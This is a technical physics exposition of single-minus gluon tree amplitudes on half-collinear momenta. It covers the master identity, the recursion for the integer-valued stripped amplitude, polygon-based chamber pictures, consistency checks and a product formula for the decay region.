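$$-\frac i2\Big(\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}\Big)\,\delta(\langle12\rangle)\,\delta(\langle23\rangle),$$

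where $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ is the sign of $[ij]$. The factors $|[12]|$ and $|[23]|$ from rescaling the delta functions cancel between the two sides. The rest of momentum conservation then makes $\lambda_4$ proportional to the other three spinors. Up to a constant factor, this is the four-gluon amplitude that Guevara and colleagues report.

In the earlier numerical example, $[12][34]=8$ and $[23][41]=5$ are both positive, so the two contributions add. If one product were positive and the other negative, the contributions would cancel even on half-collinear momenta. The amplitude can therefore still be zero on these momenta, even though the old proofs fail there.

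### The identity for more terms

Amplitudes with more gluons have more propagators, so Guevara and colleagues generalise the identity to any number of terms. They call the result the master identity:

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\prod_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{b_j+i\epsilon}\right)\delta\Big(\sum_k a_kb_k\Big)=i^{1-n}\left(\prod_i\Theta(a_i)-\prod_i\Theta(-a_i)\right)\prod_i\delta(b_i).$$

The step function $\Theta(a)$ is 1 for positive $a$ and 0 for negative $a$. If no $b_j$ is zero, the sum on the left is $\sum a_kb_k$ divided by the product of all the $b_j$, so it vanishes. The right-hand side is nonzero only if all the $a_i$ have the same sign.

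The proof borrows a technique from time-ordered perturbation theory, a form of quantum theory that organises a process by the order in which its interactions happen. It treats each $b_i$ as an energy and Fourier transforms it to a time $t_i$. The delta function on the left becomes an integral over a new variable $\gamma$. Each factor $1/(b_j+i\epsilon)$ becomes a step function $\Theta(\gamma a_j-t_j)$, because the sign of the $i\epsilon$ makes the transform zero on one side. The $i$-th term lacks the factor with $b_i$ and instead contains $a_i\,\delta(\gamma a_i-t_i)$, which is the derivative of $\Theta(\gamma a_i-t_i)$ with respect to $\gamma$.

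Summing over $i$ therefore gives the derivative of a product, by the ordinary product rule. Up to constants, the integral over $\gamma$ is the difference between the values of the product at the two ends:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}d\gamma\,\frac{d}{d\gamma}\prod_i\Theta(\gamma a_i-t_i)=\prod_i\Theta(a_i)-\prod_i\Theta(-a_i).$$

As $\gamma$ increases, each step function switches from 0 to 1 if its $a_i$ is positive and from 1 to 0 if its $a_i$ is negative. If both signs occur, the product of the step functions is 0 at both ends, so the difference between its end values is zero. If all the $a_i$ are positive, the product goes from 0 to 1, and if all are negative, it goes from 1 to 0. The difference does not depend on the times $t_i$, and the Fourier transform of a constant is a delta function, which gives the factors $\delta(b_i)$.

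With three terms, the bracket of step functions is

$$\tfrac14\big(\mathrm{sg}\,a_1+\mathrm{sg}\,a_2+\mathrm{sg}\,a_3+\mathrm{sg}(a_1a_2a_3)\big).$$

The first three signs come from replacing both propagators in a term by delta functions. The last comes from products of two principal values, which do not fully cancel at the point where all the $b_i$ vanish. Replacing every propagator by a delta function is therefore not enough for more than four gluons.

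### From the identity to any number of gluons

The master identity corrects the proof by currents at the step where it fails. Guevara and colleagues keep the sign of each square bracket in the chain of denominators,

$$C_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\langle k,k+1\rangle+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{k,k+1}},$$

and insert this chain into the recursion. Away from half-collinear momenta it reproduces itself, which is how the earlier proof established the formula for the current. In general, however,

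$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{[\tilde\lambda_{1\cdots j}\,\tilde\lambda_{j+1\cdots n}]}{P^2+i\epsilon}\,C_{1\cdots j}\,C_{j+1\cdots n}=C_{1\cdots n}-i^{1-n}\,V\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}\delta(\langle k,k+1\rangle).$$

Here $\tilde\lambda_{1\cdots j}$ is the sum of $\tilde\lambda_1$ to $\tilde\lambda_j$, and the factor $V$ is a product of signs and step functions that depends only on the square brackets. This equation follows from the master identity when the $b_i$ are $P^2$ and the squared momenta $s_{k,k+1}$ of neighbouring pairs. The condition $\sum a_kb_k=0$ then expresses $P^2$ in terms of the brackets between neighbours, the same relation that made the sum telescope in Miller's proof.

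Because of the term with $V$, the chain alone no longer solves the recursion. The full solution sums over all ways to divide the ordered gluons into blocks of neighbours. In a block with more than one gluon, delta functions make all the $\lambda_i$ proportional to one another. A chain of denominators links the blocks.

To obtain the amplitude, one still has to multiply by $P^2$ and take $P^2$ to zero, which gives zero times infinity. The master identity gives this product a definite value. For a chain of single gluons, the result is $V-\bar V$ times delta functions that make all the $\lambda_i$ proportional, where $\bar V$ is $V$ with the opposite sign inside each step function. For two plus gluons, $V$ is zero and $\bar V$ is $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, which gives the known three-gluon amplitude. For three plus gluons, $V-\bar V$ reproduces the four-gluon result above, apart from an overall sign.

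### Other derivations of the four-gluon result

Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, obtained the same four-gluon amplitude from the field equations of self-dual Yang–Mills theory. They split each propagator into a principal value and a delta function, and found that the principal values cancel between the two diagrams. In the diagram with $s_{12}$, the sign $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$ comes from multiplying the numerator's $[12]$ by $1/|[12]|$, a factor from the propagator's delta function. The sign $\mathrm{sg}_{34}$ comes from multiplying the numerator's $[34]$ by $1/|[34]|$, a factor from momentum conservation.

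Serrani and Skvortsov then ask how much the result depends on the $i\epsilon$ prescription. They multiply the delta-function part of the propagator by a function $\alpha(p)$, which equals 1 for the Feynman prescription that Guevara and colleagues use. For the advanced and retarded propagators, which describe signals travelling only backwards or only forwards in time, $\alpha$ is plus or minus the sign of the energy. The $s_{12}$ term of the four-gluon amplitude is multiplied by $\alpha(p_1+p_2)$, and the $s_{23}$ term by $\alpha(p_2+p_3)$. The terms still cancel at generic momenta for any prescription, but the amplitude on half-collinear momenta depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were zero, so that propagators were pure principal values, the amplitude would vanish there too.

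*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4*, from August 2026, takes a less direct route through curved spacetime. It studies correlators, which measure how fields at different points on the boundary of anti-de Sitter space are related. Each gluon has a three-component boundary momentum $\vec k_i$ and an energy $k_i=|\vec k_i|$. The correlators can become infinite when the energies, continued to complex values, add up to zero. This condition supplies the fourth component of momentum conservation, and the coefficient of the infinity is the flat-spacetime amplitude.

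For one minus and three plus gluons the coefficient is a sum of two terms, one for each way of pairing neighbouring gluons. Four vectors in three dimensions are always linearly dependent, and from this fact the paper derives a relation of the form

$$(\text{a factor built from the momenta})\times(\text{the sum of the two terms})=0 .$$

For generic momenta the factor is not zero, so the sum must be. On half-collinear momenta the factor vanishes and the relation says nothing about the sum, just as $\langle12\rangle A_n=0$ says nothing about $A_n$ when $\langle12\rangle=0$. The paper then adds $i\epsilon$ to the denominators. The principal values cancel again, and the delta functions leave

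$$-\frac12\Big(\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}\Big)\,\delta(\langle12\rangle)\,\delta(\langle13\rangle)\,\delta(\langle14\rangle)$$

times the remaining momentum conservation and a helicity factor. This is the amplitude of Guevara and colleagues up to overall normalisation.

The starting point is quite different from a sum of flat-space Feynman diagrams, so the agreement is a useful check on the algebra. It does not test the choice of prescription, because the $i\epsilon$ is put in by hand at the end. The work is also not fully independent, since Strominger is an author of both papers. Serrani and Skvortsov are not authors of either.

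### Why every angle bracket has to vanish

The counting argument fails as soon as a single $\langle1a\rangle$ is zero, so it does not rule out nonzero amplitudes even where only two gluons have proportional spinors. Guevara and colleagues state that, by induction on the number of gluons, the amplitude can be nonzero only where all the $\langle ij\rangle$ vanish, which is a much smaller set of momenta.

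They do not print the induction, but its outline is easy to reconstruct. A delta function from a propagator puts that internal line on shell and splits the diagram into two smaller tree amplitudes. The internal gluon counts as plus on one side and minus on the other, so the two sides together have two minus gluons. All-plus trees are zero, and each side must therefore be a single-minus amplitude. If the claim holds for these smaller amplitudes, the gluons on each side all have proportional $\lambda$ spinors. The internal gluon belongs to both sides, so all the external spinors are proportional to its spinor and hence to one another. The starting point is the three-gluon amplitude, for which momentum conservation already requires the angle brackets to vanish. (This outline leaves out the contributions from products of principal values, which the master identity handles.)

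Supersymmetry leads to the same conclusion more quickly, if its identities remain valid with the $i\epsilon$ included. They require $\langle1k\rangle A_n=0$ for every plus gluon $k$, so the amplitude can survive only where every $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $\lambda_1$. Moreover, the equation $x f(x)=0$ has nonzero solutions if $f$ may be a distribution, namely the multiples of $\delta(x)$. Applied to all the plus gluons together, this gives

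$$A_n\ \propto\ \delta(\langle12\rangle)\,\delta(\langle13\rangle)\cdots\delta(\langle1n\rangle),$$

the same product of delta functions that Guevara and colleagues put in front of their stripped amplitude. The identity that physicists had used since 1977 to show that the amplitude is zero thus allows exactly this form, and leaves only the coefficient to be calculated.

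## What value does the amplitude take in the half-collinear regime?

On half-collinear momenta the single-minus amplitude is a fixed product of delta functions and spinor factors, multiplied by a coefficient that is always an integer. Guevara and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal A_n=i^{2-n}\,H\,A_{1\cdots n}\,D,$$

with

$$H=\frac{\langle r1\rangle^{n+1}}{\prod_{a=2}^{n}\langle ra\rangle},\qquad D=\delta^2\Big(\sum_{i}\langle ri\rangle\tilde\lambda_i\Big)\prod_{a=2}^{n}\delta(\langle1a\rangle).$$

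Gluon 1 has negative helicity, $\lambda_r$ is a reference spinor, and the integer $A_{1\cdots n}$ is the stripped amplitude.

The delta functions in $D$ confine the amplitude to half-collinear momenta and conserve momentum there. $H$ is the helicity factor, which makes the amplitude scale correctly. Multiplying $\lambda_1$ by a positive number $t$ multiplies the numerator by $t^{n+1}$ and each of the $n-1$ delta functions by $t^{-1}$, because $\delta(tx)=\delta(x)/t$. The total is $t^2$, which is the correct scaling for a minus gluon. A plus gluon appears once in the denominator and once in a delta function, which gives $t^{-2}$. The combinations $\langle ri\rangle\tilde\lambda_i$ do not scale, so neither does the stripped amplitude.

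The amplitude does not depend on the reference spinor $\lambda_r$. Replacing $\lambda_r$ with $a\lambda_r+b\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the spinor common to all the gluons, multiplies every $\langle ri\rangle$ by $a$. This multiplies the helicity factor by $a^2$ and the delta function for momentum conservation by $a^{-2}$, so the two factors cancel.

A negative $t$ is more awkward, since delta functions respond only to its absolute value. Brandhuber and colleagues show that the stripped amplitude carries a leftover sign in that case, and they define a modified version without it. The sign is absent in the normalisation $\lambda_i=(1,z_i)$. There the choice $\lambda_r=(0,1)$ gives $H=1$ and turns $D$ into the product of delta functions of $z_1-z_a$ and $\sum\tilde\lambda_i$ given earlier, so that

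$$\mathcal A_n=i^{2-n}\,A_{1\cdots n}\,D.$$

This normalisation hides some of the energy dependence, because it puts all of $\omega_i$ into $\tilde\lambda_i$ and gives the polarisation vectors a dimension. Sharing $|\omega_i|$ equally between the two spinors makes the polarisation vectors dimensionless and produces an extra factor

$$\left|\frac{\omega_1}{\omega_2\omega_3\cdots\omega_n}\right|.$$

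The full amplitude therefore depends on the energies and grows when a plus gluon has little energy. The stripped amplitude depends on the $\tilde\lambda_i$ only through signs.

### Chambers and walls

For three and four gluons the stripped amplitudes are

$$A_{123}=\mathrm{sg}_{12},\qquad A_{1234}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}+\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$ is again the sign of $[ij]$. With more gluons, the formulas also contain signs of brackets between sums. For example, $\mathrm{sg}_{1,23}$ is the sign of $[\tilde\lambda_1,\tilde\lambda_2+\tilde\lambda_3]=[12]+[13]$.

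A small change in the momenta does not alter the sign of a nonzero bracket, so the half-collinear regime divides into regions, called chambers, in which the stripped amplitude is constant. The stripped amplitude can jump at the walls between chambers, where one of the brackets is zero.

The $\tilde\lambda_i$, taken in colour order, form the sides of a polygon that gives a picture of the walls. The sum of several consecutive sides is the straight line from one corner to another. Every bracket in these formulas pairs two neighbouring groups of consecutive gluons, so it involves three corners, and its sign depends on whether the triangle they form runs clockwise or anticlockwise. A wall is a set of momenta for which three corners lie on one straight line. Brandhuber and colleagues use essentially the same corners, called dual momenta, to write the brackets in a way that does not depend on how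 the spinors are normalised.

For four gluons, the signs $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, $\mathrm{sg}_{23}$, $\mathrm{sg}_{34}$ and $\mathrm{sg}_{41}$ are the directions in which the outline turns at its four corners, and the formula sorts quadrilaterals by shape:

- If the quadrilateral is convex, all four turns have the same sign and the stripped amplitude is $+1$.
- If it has a dent, one turn differs from the other three. The two products in the formula then cancel, and the stripped amplitude is 0.
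- If two sides cross, as in a bow tie, two successive turns go one way and two go the other. Both products are negative, which gives $-1$.

Turns that alternate in direction would also give $+1$, but no closed quadrilateral has them. Momentum conservation implies $[12]+[34]=[23]+[41]$, so $[12]$ and $[34]$ cannot both be positive while $[23]$ and $[41]$ are both negative, or the reverse.

### Four gluons in numbers

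The preprint's convention for the square bracket is $[ij]=\omega_i\omega_j(\tilde z_i-\tilde z_j)$. This reverses the sign of every bracket in the earlier example with small whole numbers, but the four-gluon formula contains only products of two signs, so its value does not change. The table gives that example and two others, all with $\tilde\lambda_1$ equal to minus the sum of the other three vectors.

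| $\tilde\lambda_2,\ \tilde\lambda_3,\ \tilde\lambda_4$ | $\tilde\lambda_1$ | $[12]$ | $[23]$ | $[34]$ | $[41]$ | $A_{1234}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0),\ (1,1),\ (1,3)$ | $(-3,-4)$ | $-4$ | $-1$ | $-2$ | $-5$ | $+1$ |
| $(1,0),\ (1,2),\ (1,\tfrac12)$ | $(-3,-\tfrac52)$ | $-\tfrac52$ | $-2$ | $+\tfrac32$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $(1,1),\ (1,2),\ (1,-\tfrac32)$ | $(-3,-\tfrac32)$ | $+\tfrac32$ | $-1$ | $+\tfrac72$ | $+6$ | $0$ |

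In the top row, $\omega_1=-3$ and $\tilde z_1=4/3$, so $[12]=-3\times1\times(4/3-0)=-4$. All four brackets are negative, so both products of signs are $+1$ and half their sum is 1. Between the top and middle rows, $[34]$ and $[41]$ change sign, so both products become $-1$ and half their sum is $-1$. Between the middle and bottom rows, only $[12]$ changes sign. The product $\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}$ becomes $+1$ while the other stays $-1$, so their sum is 0.

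One can watch the jumps by moving a single gluon. Keep $\tilde\lambda_2=(1,0)$ and $\tilde\lambda_3=(1,2)$, and let $\tilde\lambda_4=(1,y)$ for a variable number $y$. The brackets are then

$$[12]=-(2+y),\quad[23]=-2,\quad[34]=2-y,\quad[41]=2-2y .$$

For $y$ above 2 all of them are negative and the stripped amplitude is $+1$. As $y$ falls past 2, $[34]$ becomes positive and the value drops to 0. It drops again to $-1$ at $y=1$, where $[41]$ changes sign, and returns to 0 at $y=-2$, where $[12]$ does. Crossing a single wall always changes the four-gluon value by exactly one, because it reverses one of the two products. (At the wall itself one sign is undefined, so the statement that the value is an integer applies inside the chambers.)

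### The recursion

Guevara and colleagues give a recursion that determines the stripped amplitude for any number of gluons. The recursion is equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams, but slightly simpler. It comes from the corrected calculation with Berends–Giele currents, in which the gluons divide into blocks and delta functions make all the $\lambda_i$ within a block proportional to one another.

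The plus gluons, in colour order, form the list $(2,3,\ldots,n)$. An ordered partition cuts this list into blocks of consecutive gluons without rearranging it. For example, the list $(2,3,4)$ has four ordered partitions: $(2|3|4)$, $(23|4)$, $(2|34)$ and $(234)$. Each block $S$ has a total spinor $\tilde\lambda_S$, the sum of the $\tilde\lambda_i$ of its gluons.

Next comes the vertex factor $V$, which depends on the total spinors of the blocks. If they are $K_1,\ldots,K_m$, then

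$$V_{K_1\cdots K_m}=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\mathrm{sg}[K_kK_{k+1}]\;\Theta\!\left(-\frac{[K_1+\cdots+K_k,\;K_{k+1}+\cdots+K_m]}{[K_kK_{k+1}]}\right).$$

$V$ has one factor for each gap between neighbouring blocks. The bracket in the numerator pairs everything to the left of the gap with everything to the right, and the bracket in the denominator pairs only the two blocks next to the gap. The step function is 1 if these brackets have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. $V$ is therefore the product of the signs $\mathrm{sg}[K_kK_{k+1}]$ if the two brackets have opposite signs at every gap, and zero otherwise.

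This condition comes from the master identity, whose right-hand side is nonzero only if all the numbers $a_i$ have the same sign. In the recursion for the currents, one of the $a_i$ is the product of all the brackets between neighbouring blocks. Each of the others is this product with one bracket replaced by minus the corresponding left–right bracket. The $a_i$ therefore all have the same sign exactly when every step function in $V$ equals 1.

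The companion factor $\bar V$ is the same expression without the minus sign inside $\Theta$, so it is nonzero only if the two brackets agree in sign at every gap. For a single block, both factors equal 1 by definition. For two blocks, the numerator and denominator are the same bracket, which gives $V=0$ and $\bar V=\mathrm{sg}[K_1K_2]$.

The preamplitude $\bar A_S$ is the number that multiplies the delta functions of a block $S$ in the current. It is 1 for one gluon and 0 for two. For a longer block,

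$$\bar A_S=-\sum_{\text{3 or more blocks}}V_{\tilde\lambda_{S_1}\cdots\tilde\lambda_{S_m}}\;\bar A_{S_1}\cdots\bar A_{S_m},$$

where the sum runs over the ordered partitions of $S$ into at least three smaller blocks. Since the smaller blocks have fewer gluons, their preamplitudes are already known.

The last step puts the remaining gluon on shell, and this replaces $V$ with the difference $V-\bar V$:

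$$A_{1\cdots n}=-\sum_{\text{ordered partitions of }(2,\ldots,n)}\big(V-\bar V\big)_{\tilde\lambda_{S_1}\cdots\tilde\lambda_{S_m}}\;\bar A_{S_1}\cdots\bar A_{S_m}.$$

The single-block partition contributes nothing because its $V$ and $\bar V$ are both 1. Guevara and colleagues start the sum at two blocks in the parallel formula of their graviton paper.

The stripped amplitude is an integer because $V$ and $\bar V$ can each be only 1, 0 or $-1$, and every step of the recursion adds and multiplies such numbers. The fractions in the explicit formulas come only from writing each step function as $\Theta(x)=\frac12(1+\mathrm{sg}\,x)$.

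For three gluons the only partition that contributes is $(2|3)$, and the result is $\bar V_{23}=\mathrm{sg}_{23}$. This equals $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$ by momentum conservation.

For four gluons, any partition of $(2,3,4)$ with a block of two drops out, since the preamplitude of that block is zero. Only $(2|3|4)$ is left, so $A_{1234}=\bar V_{234}-V_{234}$. Momentum conservation turns the left–right brackets into $[\tilde\lambda_2,\tilde\lambda_3+\tilde\lambda_4]=[12]$ and $[\tilde\lambda_2+\tilde\lambda_3,\tilde\lambda_4]=[41]$. With $x=\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{23}$ and $y=\mathrm{sg}_{34}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}$,

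$$A_{1234}=\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\big(\Theta(x)\Theta(y)-\Theta(-x)\Theta(-y)\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\,(x+y).$$

Multiplying out gives the four-gluon formula above, since the square of a sign is 1.

Five gluons are the first case in which a preamplitude of more than one gluon matters. The list $(2,3,4,5)$ has eight ordered partitions, of which three contribute: the one with four single gluons, and the two with a block of three. The result is

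$$A_{12345}=\bar V_{2345}-V_{2345}-\mathrm{sg}_{51}\,V_{234}-\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,V_{345}.$$

### Consistency checks

The recursion treats one gluon differently from the rest and builds the answer from step functions with no obvious symmetry. Guevara and colleagues therefore tested the result against five properties that colour-ordered amplitudes must have.

Cyclicity, reflection and U(1) decoupling are the relations described earlier for any colour-ordered amplitude. Here cyclicity also means that the stripped amplitude does not depend on which gluon has negative helicity. In the four-gluon formula, rotating the labels exchanges the two products, and reversing the labels flips two signs in each product, so the formula satisfies both cyclicity and reflection.

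For four gluons, U(1) decoupling requires three amplitudes to add up to zero:

$$A_{1234}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}),$$
$$A_{1342}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{21}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{13}\,\mathrm{sg}_{42}),$$
$$A_{1423}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{14}+\mathrm{sg}_{31}\,\mathrm{sg}_{42}).$$

Since $\mathrm{sg}_{ji}=-\mathrm{sg}_{ij}$, the six products cancel in pairs and the sum is zero. For the momenta in the top row of the table, the three values are $+1$, $-1$ and $0$.

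The same three values, $+1$, $0$ and $-1$, occur in some order for any generic half-collinear momenta. The three colour orders correspond to three ways of arranging the same four sides into a closed polygon. Only the arrangement that takes the sides in order of their direction is convex, and its stripped amplitude is $+1$. The other two amplitudes can each only be $0$ or $-1$, and they must add up to $-1$ by decoupling. So when the amplitude is zero in one colour order, it is nonzero in the other two.

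The Kleiss–Kuijf relations generalise U(1) decoupling to cases where several gluons move past the others while keeping their own order. They reduce the $(n-1)!$ cyclic orders to $(n-2)!$ independent amplitudes, for example from 24 to 6 for five gluons. The preprint gives the instance

$$A_{12345}+A_{12354}+A_{12435}+A_{14235}=0,$$

in which only gluon 4 moves, so this instance is also a case of U(1) decoupling.

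Weinberg's soft theorem concerns a gluon whose energy goes to zero. The amplitude must then become the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known soft factor. When the soft gluon is gluon $n$ and the spinors are normalised to $\lambda_i=(1,z_i)$, the soft factor is

$$\frac{1}{z_n-z_1+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{n1}}-\frac{1}{z_n-z_{n-1}+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{n,n-1}},$$

up to an overall sign convention. The remaining gluons are half-collinear, so $z_{n-1}=z_1$ and the principal values cancel. What is left is a delta function that makes $z_n$ equal to the other $z_i$, with a coefficient made of two signs. For the stripped amplitude the theorem therefore requires

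$$\lim_{\omega_n\to0}A_{1\cdots n}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n1}\big)A_{1\cdots n-1}.$$

The four-gluon formula passes this test too. When $\tilde\lambda_4$ shrinks to zero, the other three vectors add up to zero, so $\mathrm{sg}_{23}=\mathrm{sg}_{12}$. The formula becomes $\frac12(\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41})\,\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, where $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$ is the three-gluon amplitude. In the polygon picture, gluon 4 is a very short side. The stripped amplitude stays nonzero in the limit if the outline turns the same way at both ends of that side, and vanishes otherwise.

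These properties are easy to check for four gluons but hard to see in the recursion when there are more. Guevara and colleagues say they verified all five by explicit calculation and leave the details to a later publication.

### Five and six gluons

Written with sign functions alone, the five-gluon result in the preprint has eight terms:

$$\begin{aligned}A_{12345}=\tfrac14\big[&\mathrm{sg}_{51}\mathrm{sg}_{34}\mathrm{sg}_{2,34}+\mathrm{sg}_{51}\mathrm{sg}_{23}\mathrm{sg}_{23,4}+\mathrm{sg}_{45}\mathrm{sg}_{23}\mathrm{sg}_{1,23}\\&+\mathrm{sg}_{45}\mathrm{sg}_{12}\mathrm{sg}_{12,3}+\mathrm{sg}_{12}\mathrm{sg}_{34}\mathrm{sg}_{12,34}+\mathrm{sg}_{51}\mathrm{sg}_{45}\mathrm{sg}_{12,34}\\&-\mathrm{sg}_{51}\mathrm{sg}_{2,34}\mathrm{sg}_{23,4}-\mathrm{sg}_{45}\mathrm{sg}_{1,23}\mathrm{sg}_{12,3}\big].\end{aligned}$$

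The formula contains ten different brackets, one for each choice of three corners of the pentagon. If the pentagon is convex, all ten have the same sign. Six terms then have that sign and two have the opposite sign, so the stripped amplitude is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which way the outline runs.

The stripped amplitude can also be larger. When the five sides form a five-pointed star drawn in one stroke, the five brackets between neighbouring gluons share one sign and the five that contain sums have the opposite sign. All eight terms then have the same sign, so the stripped amplitude is $2$ or $-2$. The shorter formula from the recursion gives the same answer, because $V_{2345}$ and $\bar V_{2345}$ are zero and $V_{234}$ and $V_{345}$ are 1.

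Serrani and Skvortsov partly check these results independently. Besides the field-equation calculation described earlier, they worked in light-cone gauge, with one scalar field for each helicity. For three gluons they find $\mathrm{sg}_{12}$, which matches the preprint exactly. For four gluons they find $\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}$. The missing factor of ½ is a matter of normalisation, because they replace each propagator with a delta function and omit its numerical coefficient.

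For five gluons, they work out one of the five planar diagrams with only three-gluon vertices, the one where gluons 2 and 3 join and gluons 4 and 5 join. Replacing both its propagators with delta functions gives $\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{45}\,\mathrm{sg}_{1,23}$, which is one of the eight terms above. Relabelling the gluons gives the other four diagrams, which match four more terms. So the first five terms of the formula are the five diagrams with every internal line on shell.

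The last three terms have no such diagram. Serrani and Skvortsov note that another kind of contribution exists, and it follows from the master identity that these contributions come from products of principal values. Their calculation leaves them out and does not cover six gluons, so it confirms the full answer only for three and four gluons.

The explicit formulas become unwieldy quickly:

| Gluons | Terms in the stripped amplitude |
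|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 32 |

After printing the 32 terms for six gluons, Guevara and colleagues remark: "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

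## Is there a simple formula for any number of gluons?

There is a simple formula for any number of gluons in the decay region, which is part of the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues show that the stripped amplitude there is a product of $n-2$ short factors, and that its value is always $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. *Gluons and Knots* (Guevara, October 2026) gives a formula for the whole regime, but it requires some knot theory.

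### The decay region

A set of half-collinear momenta belongs to the decay region, $\mathcal R_1$ in the preprint, if in at least one frame

$$\omega_1<0,\qquad \omega_a>0\quad\text{for } a=2,\ldots,n .$$

In such a frame gluon 1 comes in and decays into the other $n-1$ gluons.

The definition mentions a frame because the signs of the $\omega_i$ depend on the frame. Each $\omega_i$ is the first component of $\tilde\lambda_i$, and the symmetries of Klein space can mix the two components. In the earlier example, $\tilde\lambda_1=(-3,-4)$ and the other three are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The transformation $(x,y)\to(x-\tfrac12y,\,y)$ has determinant 1, so it is a symmetry, and it turns the four vectors into $(-1,-4)$, $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,1)$ and $(-\tfrac12,3)$. Gluon 4 now has negative $\omega$ as well, so the decay of one gluon into three has become a collision of two gluons that produces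 two.

Whether a line separates the vectors does not depend on the frame. In the original frame, the vertical axis separates $\tilde\lambda_1$ from the other three vectors. The symmetries act on the plane as linear maps, which take a line through the origin to another such line and keep vectors that were on opposite sides of the first line on opposite sides of the second. So the decay region consists of the momenta for which some line through the origin separates $\tilde\lambda_1$ from all the other $\tilde\lambda_a$. We only need to check that the other $n-1$ vectors lie on one side of such a line, since momentum conservation then puts $\tilde\lambda_1$ on the other side.

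This condition does not depend on the colour order, so the region contains the same momenta for every order. The incoming gluon also does not have to be the one with negative helicity, because the stripped amplitude is the same whichever gluon has negative helicity.

### The product formula

In the decay region the long explicit formulas shrink. The eight terms for five gluons become a product of three factors, and the 32 terms for six gluons become a product of four. GPT‑5.2 Pro conjectured that the pattern continues for every $n$:

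$$A_{1\cdots n}=\prod_{m=2}^{n-1}\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}$ is the sign of $[\tilde\lambda_1,\tilde\lambda_2+\cdots+\tilde\lambda_m]$. Half the sum of two signs is $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, so the product can have no other value.

Both signs have a simple meaning in a frame where only $\omega_1$ is negative. Factor $m$ belongs to the cut between gluons $m$ and $m+1$, which divides the outgoing gluons into a left group, $2$ to $m$, and a right group, $m+1$ to $n$. The sign $\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}$ is $-1$ if $\tilde z$ rises from gluon $m$ to gluon $m+1$ and $+1$ if it falls. The sign $\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}$ makes the same comparison between the groups: it is $-1$ if the average $\tilde z$, weighted by $\omega$, is higher in the right group than in the left, and $+1$ if it is lower. (Gluon 1 enters because $\tilde z_1$ is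 the weighted average over all the outgoing gluons, so it lies between the two group averages.)

A factor is therefore zero if the step between the neighbours and the step between the averages go in opposite directions. If the two steps go in the same direction at every cut, the amplitude is $+1$ when the number of upward steps is even and $-1$ when it is odd.

We can picture this using the polygon whose sides are the $\tilde\lambda_i$. Since $\tilde\lambda_i=\omega_i(1,\tilde z_i)$, each side has horizontal length $\omega_i$ and slope $\tilde z_i$. Sides $2$ to $n$ form a path from left to right, and side 1 is the straight line back to the start. A corner of the path is below this line if the average slope of the path up to that corner is less than the slope of the line. So the amplitude is nonzero exactly when the path bends upwards at every corner below the line and downwards at every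 corner above it.

### Five gluons in numbers

Let the four outgoing gluons have $\omega=1$ and $\tilde z=0,1,3,6$, in colour order. Then $\tilde\lambda_1=(-4,-10)$ and $\tilde z_1=5/2$.

| Cut | Step in $\tilde z$ | Averages, left and right | $[\tilde\lambda_1,\tilde\lambda_{2\cdots m}]$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 \| 3 4 5 | $0\to1$ | $0\to 10/3$ | $-10$ | $-1$ |
| 2 3 \| 4 5 | $1\to3$ | $1/2\to 9/2$ | $-16$ | $-1$ |
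| 2 3 4 \| 5 | $3\to6$ | $4/3\to 6$ | $-14$ | $-1$ |

All the steps go up, so the stripped amplitude is $(-1)^3=-1$. The pentagon is convex in this case, and the eight-term formula also gives $-1$.

Exchanging the middle two gluons changes the order of the $\tilde z$ values to $0,3,1,6$. At the middle cut, the step now falls from 3 to 1 while the averages still rise from $3/2$ to $7/2$, so that factor is zero and the amplitude vanishes.

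The four outgoing gluons have 24 possible orders. The amplitude is $+1$ for six of them, $-1$ for six and $0$ for twelve. These values satisfy U(1) decoupling. For example, moving the gluon with $\tilde z=6$ through the others gives the orders $(6,0,1,3)$, $(0,6,1,3)$, $(0,1,6,3)$ and $(0,1,3,6)$, whose amplitudes are $0$, $+1$, $0$ and $-1$. These add up to zero, as decoupling requires.

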